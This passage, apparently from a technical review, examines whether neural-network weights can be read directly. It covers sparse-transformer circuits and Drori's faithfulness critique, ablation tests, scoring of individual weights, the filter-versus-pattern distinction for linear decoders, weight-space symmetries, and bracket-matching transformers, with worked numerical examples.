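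The sparse model and the bridges are trained together to predict code, translate activations accurately between the sparse and dense models, and match the dense model's final predictions in mixed runs. In a mixed run, the first layers of one model process a text, a bridge translates the resulting activations, and the remaining layers of the other model produce the prediction.

The researchers then used a bridge to edit a four-layer dense model. For a text with a double-quoted string, they calculated how the sparse model's channel for quote type would change if the quote were single. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single closing quote. A similar edit raised the probability of a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker.

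These edits show that the dense model's output depends on the translated pattern of activity, but not that the dense model computes the pattern with the same connections. Two edits are also a small sample.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the sparse model altogether. They take a trained weight matrix W and approximate it as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

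W ≈ AB

Each number passed from one factor to the other depends on a few inputs and directly affects a few outputs, so it can serve as a node. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data that rival methods needed for equally accurate replacements, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer active connections. The researchers tested models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix in that model. They evaluated the circuits with mean ablation, keeping only the chosen nodes in one test and removing only those nodes in another. Any weakness in this method also affects their results.

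### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment and then tested whether the circuits match what the full model does. The models had two layers and learned from short English stories. In the sparse models, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

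Drori's pruning differed from the original in one important way. It set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. (One reply to the post reports generally finding the opposite.)

Earlier results had already given a reason to be suspicious of pruning. As Drori points out, researchers had made image networks with random weights perform well just by choosing which parts to mask. Pruning is a kind of training, since it searches many combinations of parts for one that gives the right answers. A model with 5,000 nodes, for example, contains about 10⁷⁸ different sets of 30 nodes.

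Drori therefore pruned a model for a task that makes no sense. In the real task, the model had to continue "when Leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is some reassurance, but a circuit of 30 nodes can evidently perform a task that the full model never learned.

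The circuit for the real task lacks an important step. The full model has an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the sentence mostly reflects the name. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

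Other nodes changed their role. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Pruning does not alter a node's weights, but it does alter what the node receives. Suppose a node adds the output of a unit that is 1 for any name and subtracts the output of a unit that is 1 for female names:

| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
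| First unit set to zero | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The difference between the sexes is the same in both rows, so the model can still do the task, but a label based on the pruned model would be wrong for the full one. The mismatch is worse in Drori's other examples. In one, a node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

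The last test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences where the two people were of opposite sexes, and for these there are two rules that work:

- choose the pronoun that fits the first name
- choose the pronoun that does not fit the second name

The rules disagree when both people are of the same sex. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-sex sentences. They followed the second rule, although the full model followed something closer to the first. The runs shared settings that Drori had tuned beforehand, so they are not fully independent.

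Part of the trouble may come from a step that divides the residual stream vector by its overall size before each layer and before the final scores. Suppose the part that favours the right answer has a strength of 1 in a vector of size 10, which gives 0.1 after the division. If pruning halves that part but shrinks the whole vector to size 2, the result is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so the pruned model favours the right answer more strongly than the full one. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-sex sentences better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller.

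Drori concludes that the tests show a fault in the pruning but give little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Zero ablation may have made matters worse. Drori suspects in hindsight that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing "he" or "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. The 16-fold difference in size is the most doubtful result, because it compares circuits that this kind of pruning produced. Drori suggests measuring it again with a method that selects for faithfulness. The explanations of quotes and brackets are better supported, since some of the evidence for them comes from the full model.

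Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, reach a similar conclusion on a different task. They trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs, and compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was high between the top ten attention heads but low between groups of connections, where it was sometimes close to chance. However, many heads had tied scores, and the software had always broken the ties in the same order. When ties were broken at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply. A claim that two models share a circuit may therefore depend on a software detail such as how ties are broken.

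### Harder ablation tests

Gao and colleagues had themselves said that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter procedure, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with its values on other texts, instead of a fixed average. It also swaps activations that should be equivalent under the explanation. Their circuits do not fully pass, and in early experiments even the first requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They still preferred mean ablation to activation patching between paired prompts, because patching misses any part of a circuit that behaves the same way in both prompts. For example, if both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, patching misses the nodes that copy the name.

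A reply to Drori's post proposes another remedy. The replier had seen similar problems when pruning other models, and attributes them to removing every unwanted node at once. Take a model with the output:

output = x + a − b

If a and b are always equal, removing both changes nothing, so the test wrongly classes both as irrelevant, even though removing only one changes the output. Pruning can therefore select nodes to remove so that the resulting errors cancel out, or even add up to the target answer.

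The remedy is to remove only some of the unwanted nodes, chosen either at random or by an opposing program that searches for the most damaging selection. A circuit passes only if its answers stay the same under all of these partial removals. Drori's nonsense circuit would very probably fail this test, because restoring some of the nodes that normally predict "he" or "she" should bring back the normal answers.

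Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method that splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts. On each text, removing any combination of the unimportant parts should leave the output unchanged. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so they sample some at random and use gradient ascent to search for others that make the error as large as possible. This search has to be limited, because an unrestricted one could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The reply to Drori mentions one way to limit it, which is to use the same set of removals for a whole batch of texts. Braun and colleagues applied their method to a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

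### Describing one weight at a time

Sparse training can also be tested without pruning. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model and examined when its absence matters. They sampled nonzero weights from Gao and colleagues' sparse model, a sparse and a dense model by Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

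For each weight, they first ran the model on a large body of text with and without it, and recorded where the predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote about 100 candidate Python functions for the weight. Each function is short and returns true or false for every token. One such function returns true when the token is "import" or "from". They then used two measurements to choose among the candidates.

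Let L be the model's loss with the weight in place and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Two further runs restore the weight in some places only. In one, which gives the loss L₁, the weight is back wherever the function answers yes. In the other, which gives L₂, it is back wherever the function answers no. The scores are:

recovery = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = (L₀ − L₂) / (L₀ − L)

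Recovery and inverse measure how much of the increase in loss from removing a weight is undone by restoring it in some places. For recovery, the weight is restored only where its description applies, and for inverse, it is restored everywhere else. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose a weight is described as acting on numbers, and removing it raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it on numbers alone lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on everything except numbers lowers the loss to 2.008, inverse is 0.2.

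A weight counted as explained if recovery was at least 0.75 and the inverse was at most 0.25. The description also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because one that applied to every token would have perfect recovery but explain nothing. A function that returned true on a random 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, far from meeting either threshold. The "import" or "from" description had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

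The researchers then repeated the scoring on text that the language model had not seen, divided into ten separate samples. In the strictest count, a weight had to pass on unseen text and also score reliably above the level of an unexplained weight, so that one lucky sample was not enough. The shares of nonzero weights that met this standard were:

| Model | Weights robustly explained |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
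| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the best comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share about sixfold between them, and the comparison involved no pruning, so Drori's objections to the circuits don't apply. But most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models remained unexplained.

The study's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. An earlier version, presented at the ICML conference, reports the rates for passing on a single unseen sample as 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The abstract's range falls between the single-sample rates for sparse models and the robust ones, so it probably reflects a test of intermediate strictness. Stricter tests lower the rates for all the models, but proportionally more for the dense ones. In the sparse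 models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample to another, compared with 47% in Pythia, where about half of the variation was therefore due to chance.

The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching models changed the share of explained weights by up to 30 percentage points, with stronger models explaining more, but the four networks stayed in the same order.

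In the string-closing circuit, the weight from channel 207 to the double-quote unit scored 0.99 and the weight from channel 205 to the single-quote unit scored 0.98 on a collection of Python code that Gao and colleagues had not used. These scores independently support two of the circuit's nine edges. The method establishes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes at those moments.

A unit's weights can also reveal more than its activations do. One hidden unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds mostly to numbers, so a person would label it a number detector from its activations. It has nine nonzero input weights, some described as applying to single digits and others to numbers of two or three digits.

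A weight with a simple purpose can still score low if the functions used to describe it have too little context. Another weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. When the functions took only the current token as input, the best description of this weight scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they also took the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

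## Why a large weight need not mark a relevant input

A large weight in a picture is easy to misread, because its input may carry no information about the answer but still help the model subtract noise from other inputs.

Neuroscientists met this problem in brain recordings. They train linear classifiers to tell from a recording what a person was doing, such as imagining moving the left or right hand, and then draw the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that even the best possible classifier can put large weights on places that are not involved in the task, and warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

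### Weights that cancel noise

Their simplest case has two inputs, or channels, which could be two electrodes. Let s be the signal of interest and d a disturbance, such as the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights are equally large, but x₂ contains none of the signal. The same thing can happen with measurements from different times. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may compare activity after the stimulus with activity before it. Both then get large weights, although the brain can't have responded before the stimulus.

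The irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so x₂ has the same average in both classes. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, which means that noise tends to push them in opposite directions. If the noise is normally distributed, the best weights are those of Fisher's discriminant:

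w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the table of variances and covariances within a class, and μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference between the class averages, (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so:

w = (3 / 0.063) × (0.15, 0.30), which is proportional to (1, 2)

The channel without any signal, x₂, gets twice the weight of x₁ because much of the noise in x₁ can be estimated from x₂. The best estimate of that noise is (−0.30 / 0.15)x₂ = −2x₂, and subtracting it from x₁ gives x₁ + 2x₂. This reduces the variance within each class from 1.02 to 0.42, and the error rate from about 7% to 1%. In Haufe and colleagues' simulated sample, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

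### From filters to patterns

To find out where the signal is, one has to ask how each channel changes when the output changes. Haufe and colleagues call the answer an activation pattern, as opposed to the filter, which is the set of weights. Suppose that every channel has an average of zero, and let ŝ = wᵀx be the classifier's output. Each channel can then be split into a part that follows the output and a remainder:

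x = aŝ + ε

The pattern a gives the strength of the output's signal in each channel, and ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the examples removes ε:

Cov(x, ŝ) = a × Var(ŝ)

Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, the left side equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance table for all the data, with both classes together. Dividing by the variance of the output gives the pattern. For several outputs at once, with one filter in each column of W, the formula becomes:

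A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹

In the numerical example, the gap between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of x₁, which makes it 3.27. With w = (1, 2):

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the output is 1 × 2.67 + 2 × 0 = 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the whole signal in x₁. The weights (1, −1) from the simpler case also give the pattern (1, 0) if s and d are uncorrelated.

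A filter and its pattern have the same shape if the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated, so a picture of first-layer weights can look quite different from the pattern.

For this kind of classifier, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class averages, which anyone could calculate without training. For a classifier that separates 4s from 9s, that difference is the average 4 minus the average 9. The resulting picture would be easy to read, but trained weights classify digits much better than class averages do, probably in part because they cancel variation that all the digits share, such as the thickness of the pen stroke.

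### Smooth and sparse filters

Haufe and colleagues argue that the penalties from earlier sections don't solve this problem, because the best filter depends on the noise as well as the signal. Suppose that ten channels contain the signal equally and only one of them is free of noise. The best filter is sparse and uses only the clean channel, even though the other nine also contain the signal. Now suppose that only one channel contains the signal, together with a disturbance that nine other channels also measure, each with some error. The best filter uses all ten channels, including the nine without any signal.

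For each of two penalties, the table gives the weights in the numerical example, scaled so that the weight of x₁ is 1, and the output's correlation with the class.

| Penalty strength λ | Weight decay | Correlation | Smoothness penalty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.92 | (1, 2) | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 0.89 | (1, 1.5) | 0.91 |
| 1.05 | (1, 0.25) | 0.85 | (1, 1.13) | 0.90 |
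| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.83 | (1, 1) | 0.89 |

The smoothness penalty never makes the weight of x₂ smaller than that of x₁. At its strongest, it makes the two weights equal, even though only one of the channels contains the signal. Weight decay does eventually remove the misleading weight, but the classifier then no longer cancels the noise and performs no better than one that uses x₁ alone. A strong L1 penalty has the same result.

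Penalties also helped somewhat in a larger simulation by Haufe and colleagues, with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal made up 10% of the data and was in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance made up 60% and was in the upper left and upper right corners. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalized classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and weight decay to 0.76. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99.

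With or without a penalty, the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. A weight that reappears in every training run may therefore belong to an input without signal.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a penalty can help the classifier isolate the signal when data are scarce, which also improves the pattern. But they recommend that researchers who have reason to expect a smooth or sparse signal apply that assumption to the pattern instead of the filter.

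### Evidence from brain recordings

Haufe and colleagues used physics to check the two kinds of picture on real electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are voltages measured on the scalp. Electrical activity from a small source in the brain spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes, forming a blurred map that physicists can predict. The recording lasted five minutes and came from 59 electrodes on one person resting with closed eyes. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components with a strong rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second. For each component's filter and pattern, they searched for the single source whose predicted map was the closest match.

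The predicted maps had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. The sources that fitted the patterns were in motor and visual areas, which agrees with earlier research on these rhythms. All the filters had their largest weights over the middle of the head, even for rhythms that came from the back. Five components from one person are a small sample, and the true sources were unknown. Still, calculating the patterns did not involve the physics of the head, so such a close match is good evidence that the patterns reflect real sources.

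Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied that the earlier examples were special cases with weak signals. They took 38 usable channels from a recording made with electrodes inside the head of a resting epilepsy patient, and randomly labelled short stretches of it "A" or "B". They added an artificial signal to some channels in the A stretches, so the noise was real but they knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it, and trained two linear classifiers. One was a support vector machine, which looks for small weights that separate the classes by a clear margin. The other also favoured using only a few channels.

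In most cases, channels without the signal were unlikely to be among the ten with the largest weights, especially when many channels carried the signal. Channels without the signal did reach the top ten when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. Testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as ground truth, also flagged some wrong channels when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted to show where the signal is.

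The two results are compatible. In the numerical example, the best weights are proportional to (1, 2) however far apart the classes are. But a support vector machine is also trained to keep its weights small, so cancelling noise brings little benefit once the signal alone separates the training examples. This probably explains why strong signals gave cleaner maps.

The reply is less reassuring for real recordings, where Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say only 2% to 20% of channels typically respond to a given condition. They also admit it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real dataset resembles. They did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, which Haufe and colleagues' argument depends on.

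### Facts about the model and facts about the data

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate what the classifier computes from where the data contain information about the class. The weights (1, 2) give an exact description of the computation. If someone raises x₂ by 1 and leaves x₁ alone, the output rises by 2. The weights mislead only when someone treats their sizes as a measure of how much each input reveals about the class.

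Whether a model "uses" an input can depend on how the input is changed. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of an object in a photograph, x₂ is the brightness of the wall behind it, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ to correct for the lighting. Turning up the lamp leaves the output the same if both brighten equally, but editing only the wall in the image file changes the output.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss why this matters in practice in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure but has no connection with age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model for diagnosing the disease will use age to work out what blood pressure to expect, so it gives age a weight. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to a person's sex either because it relies on sex to judge applicants or because it removes the influence of sex from other inputs,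 and you can't tell which from the weight alone.

Ablation also can't show whether an input carries information about the class. In the numerical example, a model without x₂ makes about seven times as many errors, which correctly shows that the model needs x₂. But performance would also fall if x₂ did carry information about the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the same point about the usual tests of whether an explanation is faithful.

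A method that reflects patterns in the data can be just as misleading about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of dividing the credit for a linear model's prediction among its inputs. One gives each input its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The other also accounts for correlations between inputs. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The second method gave some credit to body mass index, which the model had never received, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs.

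Chen and colleagues found that ranking inputs by weight and ranking them by correlation were each better for one purpose. In a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, and the predicted risk fell much more when they used the ranking by weight. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model with an L1 penalty. There, the ranking by correlation found more of the 40 genes. An L1 penalty tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero, so an input that appears blank in a picture of the weights may be just as informative as a neighboring input with a visible weight.

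### Rules for reading weights and patterns together

The two kinds of picture give different information, so a researcher can learn more by using both. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out what the combination implies about cause and effect, for both linear and nonlinear models. For each measured brain feature, they ask whether it varies with the experimental condition on its own, and whether it improves the prediction of the condition when all the other features are known. What the answers imply depends on whether the condition is a stimulus that precedes the brain activity or a response that follows it.

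| Varies with the condition | Improves the prediction | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

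Haufe and colleagues' channel x₂ doesn't vary with the class but improves the prediction, so it gives context. Other researchers had called such features confounds, a name Weichwald and colleagues reject because the features help to reveal causal structure when interpreted correctly. A classifier's weights are evidence only of whether a feature improves the prediction. Without also testing whether the feature varies with the class, a researcher can't use the weights to establish that it is an effect of a stimulus or a cause of a response.

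Weichwald and colleagues told 17 people either to rest or to plan an arm movement, and applied the rules to their EEG. All six brain sources they analyzed varied with the instruction, but only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, improved the prediction of the instruction when the other sources were known. By the rules, the instruction affected the other four only indirectly.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that separate influences never cancel exactly. It also depends on taking a failure to find an improvement as proof that there is none, which is risky here because the classifier's accuracy ranged from only 53% to 84% across people, and guessing would give about 50%.

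### Units inside a network

The same reasoning applies to a neural network, because each unit computes a weighted sum before its activation function. A unit's ideal input is proportional to its weights, but may look nothing like the inputs that usually activate the unit. For a unit with weights (1, −1) and the inputs from the first example, the ideal input has a high x₁ and a low x₂. In the data, however, x₂ is on average the same whether the weighted sum is high or low.

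Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested how much this matters in VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. For each unit, they assumed a direction for its signal, subtracted that signal from the unit's inputs, and measured how well a linear formula could predict the unit's output from what was left. If the assumed direction is right, the formula should predict poorly.

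In the first layer, using the weights as directions was partly successful. In higher layers, the weights did hardly better than random directions, while patterns did much better in every layer. Patterns had an advantage because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same measure used in the test, though the test images were new. This doesn't affect the comparison between weights and random directions. So in this network, a picture of a first-layer unit's weights is some guide to what the unit detects in real images, but a picture of a single deeper unit's weights is a poor guide.

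ReLU also changes the calculation, because a unit needs to cancel noise only when its total is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore calculated two patterns per unit, one for positive totals and one for negative. Using two patterns worked best in the fully connected layers near the output, while a single pattern did about as well in the convolutional layers.

Many methods for explaining a network's answer highlight the inputs that seem important. For a linear model, several of them return the weights or a quantity based on them, so they can also highlight irrelevant inputs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proved that most of the methods it studied assign importance to an input that only cancels noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and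 Hansen, 2025) approximates a network by a linear model around one input and converts that model's weights into a pattern. On a benchmark of nonlinear tasks, this method highlighted fewer irrelevant inputs.

Researchers who study language models face the same choice between filters and patterns when they train probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to recognise activations that would lead a model to the right answer. To choose a direction for changing the activations, they used class averages rather than the probes' weights, citing Haufe and colleagues' argument about noise.

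Averages can also hide distinctions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares activations with and without each of six properties. In one large model, a single direction accounted for 96.1% of the variation among the six average differences. The paper interprets this direction as a general sign that someone had modified the prompt. The weights of the six probes were almost at right angles, which the paper takes as evidence that the probes separate the properties. The angles alone are weak evidence, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. The weights were also nearly at right angles in another model, where the probes were less accurate.

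## Different weights for one function, and similar weights for different functions

A set of weights determines exactly one function, but many different sets of weights compute the same function. Two networks can give the same output for every input even when pictures of their weights look unrelated. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats weights as a kind of data, including work on symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same.

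### Reordering, rescaling and rotating

The simplest symmetry is that reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change the output. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion possible orders, so the order of the grids in a figure is arbitrary unless something in training made it meaningful.

In a network with sigmoid units, like the digit network, the light and dark areas of a unit's picture can also swap without changing the network's output. The sigmoid of −z is 1 minus the sigmoid of z (for example, the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27 and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73). If a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights change sign, a small adjustment to the next layer's biases therefore restores the original output. One training run may show a bright stroke on a dark background where another shows a dark stroke on a bright background.

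ReLU units allow rescaling instead:

6 · relu(x) = 2 · relu(3x)

The unit on the left has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 6. The one on the right has weights of 3 and 2. They compute the same function, but in a picture of incoming weights the right one looks three times as strong. When a figure uses one colour scale for all units, a faint unit may affect the output more than a bright one.

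Rescaling can also lower the smoothness penalty without making the picture of the weights any smoother. If the penalty covers only the first layer of a ReLU network, halving a unit's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones cuts that unit's penalty to a quarter but leaves the function unchanged. Adding weight decay closes this loophole by penalizing the larger outgoing weights. The cosine distance that Lu and colleagues used in their topographic networks also avoids it, because it ignores the size of the weights.

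If there is no activation function between two layers, the numbers passed from one to the other can also be rotated. Suppose one layer writes a signal s into a vector of two numbers and the next layer reads it back. Both layers can use the weights (1, 0), which makes the vector (s, 0). Or both can use (0.71, 0.71), which makes the vector (0.71s, 0.71s). The output is then 0.71 × 0.71s + 0.71 × 0.71s, which is s again, apart from rounding.

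| Function | Weights | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 · relu(x) | 1 in, 6 out | 37 | 7 |
| 6 · relu(x) | 3 in, 2 out | 13 | 5 |
| 6 · relu(x) | 2.45 in, 2.45 out | 12 | 4.90 |
| Pass on s | write (2, 0), read (½, 0) | 4.25 | 2.50 |
| Pass on s | write (1, 0), read (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Pass on s | write (0.71, 0.71), read (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 2.83 |

Both penalties favour balanced weights over lopsided ones. But weight decay is the same for every rotation, because (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a length of 1. Their L1 sizes are 1 and 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours the version in which a single number holds the signal. The cut-off in sparse transformers has a similar effect, since (1, 0) needs only one nonzero weight. The penalty therefore partly determines which of several equivalent sets of weights a researcher sees. The L1 version is easier to read,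 but since both networks compute the same thing, its tidiness is evidence only about the penalty.

Rotating the totals of ReLU units before applying ReLU, then rotating the results back, can change the output. If two units have totals of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the totals by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Individual ReLU units therefore have a definite identity, apart from their order and scale, while the positions in a transformer's residual stream may be arbitrary mixtures. The weights of attention heads can vary even more without changing the function. A head scores a token by multiplying a query by a key, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the score unchanged, and a picture of either matrix alone is incomplete.

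### Transformers that match brackets

Two networks can also solve the same task with weights that no reordering, rescaling or rotation would turn into each other. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that learn nested brackets, where "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a transformer has to know the last unmatched opening bracket. Programmers keep track of this with a stack, a list to which each opening bracket is added and from which it is removed when its partner arrives. An attention head could imitate a stack by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such heads.

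Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer needs no such pattern. They assumed that the first layer reports only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. The second layer must then satisfy what they call the balance condition. For every matching pair, and for every closing bracket that can come last in the text so far:

score of opening bracket − score of closing bracket = a constant

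The constant may differ from pair to pair but must not depend on the last bracket. This fixes the ratio between the attention the two partners receive, so their contributions can cancel. If both receive equal attention, for example, the opening bracket can have a value of 1 and the closing bracket a value of −1. If the opening bracket always receives twice as much attention, values of 1 and −2 cancel, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

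The proof that the condition is necessary uses very long texts. Suppose the unmatched bracket contributes a signal of size 1 and each matched pair leaves a remainder of 0.1. After 1,000 pairs, the remainders add up to 100. The transformer divides the sum by its overall size, so hardly any of the signal is left. A network that predicts perfectly at every length therefore can't leave any remainder. This part of the theorem assumes a squared-error loss and that every bracket contributes something after normalisation. The condition is also sufficient if the first layer's vectors are suitable and a large enough MLP follows the attention.

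Uniform attention, in which every earlier token counts equally, meets the condition. After "([]{}", the square and curly pairs cancel and only "(" remains, so the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets remain, the later layers can use their depths to identify which one came last. A picture of this attention pattern would be plain grey and show nothing about nesting, yet transformers that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

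Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version for networks that are nearly perfect on texts of limited length. The remainder must be small compared with the signal, and the bound tightens in proportion to the length of the texts. This version also holds when weight decay is weak enough.

Ordinary training produced a wide variety of patterns too. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on texts of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most did not have stack-like attention. To measure the variety, the researchers trained each design from 40 random starts and added up the squared differences between the attention patterns on one text:

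| Transformers compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to report only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

So two standard transformers that do the same task differ almost as much as two random patterns. But the third row gives reason to be cautious about the theorem. In the setting closest to its assumptions, training from different random starts gave quite similar patterns, even though many other patterns would have worked. Changing the learning rate or the way the first layer encodes type and depth did produce different patterns.

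The networks also did much worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues added a penalty for predictions that change when matched brackets are added to the front of a text. The penalty brought the networks closer to balance and improved their accuracy on long texts. Because a network can be balanced and still have flat attention, this penalty can improve what a network computes without making its attention easier to read.

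### Three ways to add up absolute values

In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) found three algorithms for an even simpler task, adding up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They used a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network, to produce networks with 48 hidden units. A setting called β determined how much the hypernetwork favoured simple weights over a low loss. They trained it from 33 random starts and recognised the algorithms by drawing the resulting networks as connection graphs, with strongly connected units placed close together.

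The double-sided algorithm is the only one they had expected. It gives each input two units, one for positive values and one for negative:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The algorithm they named "pudding" gives each input one unit and corrects the result with a sum that all the inputs share:

|x| = 2 · relu(x) − x

For x = −3, this is 0 + 3, and for x = 3 it is 6 − 3. The third, the convexity algorithm, adds up many units with random weights. Their sum is roughly bowl-shaped, as is the sum of the absolute values, so the answer is approximately right. The actual networks used a smooth variant of ReLU, and even their pudding networks were imperfect. The convexity algorithm always appeared first in training and sometimes developed into one of the others, and pudding was the most common.

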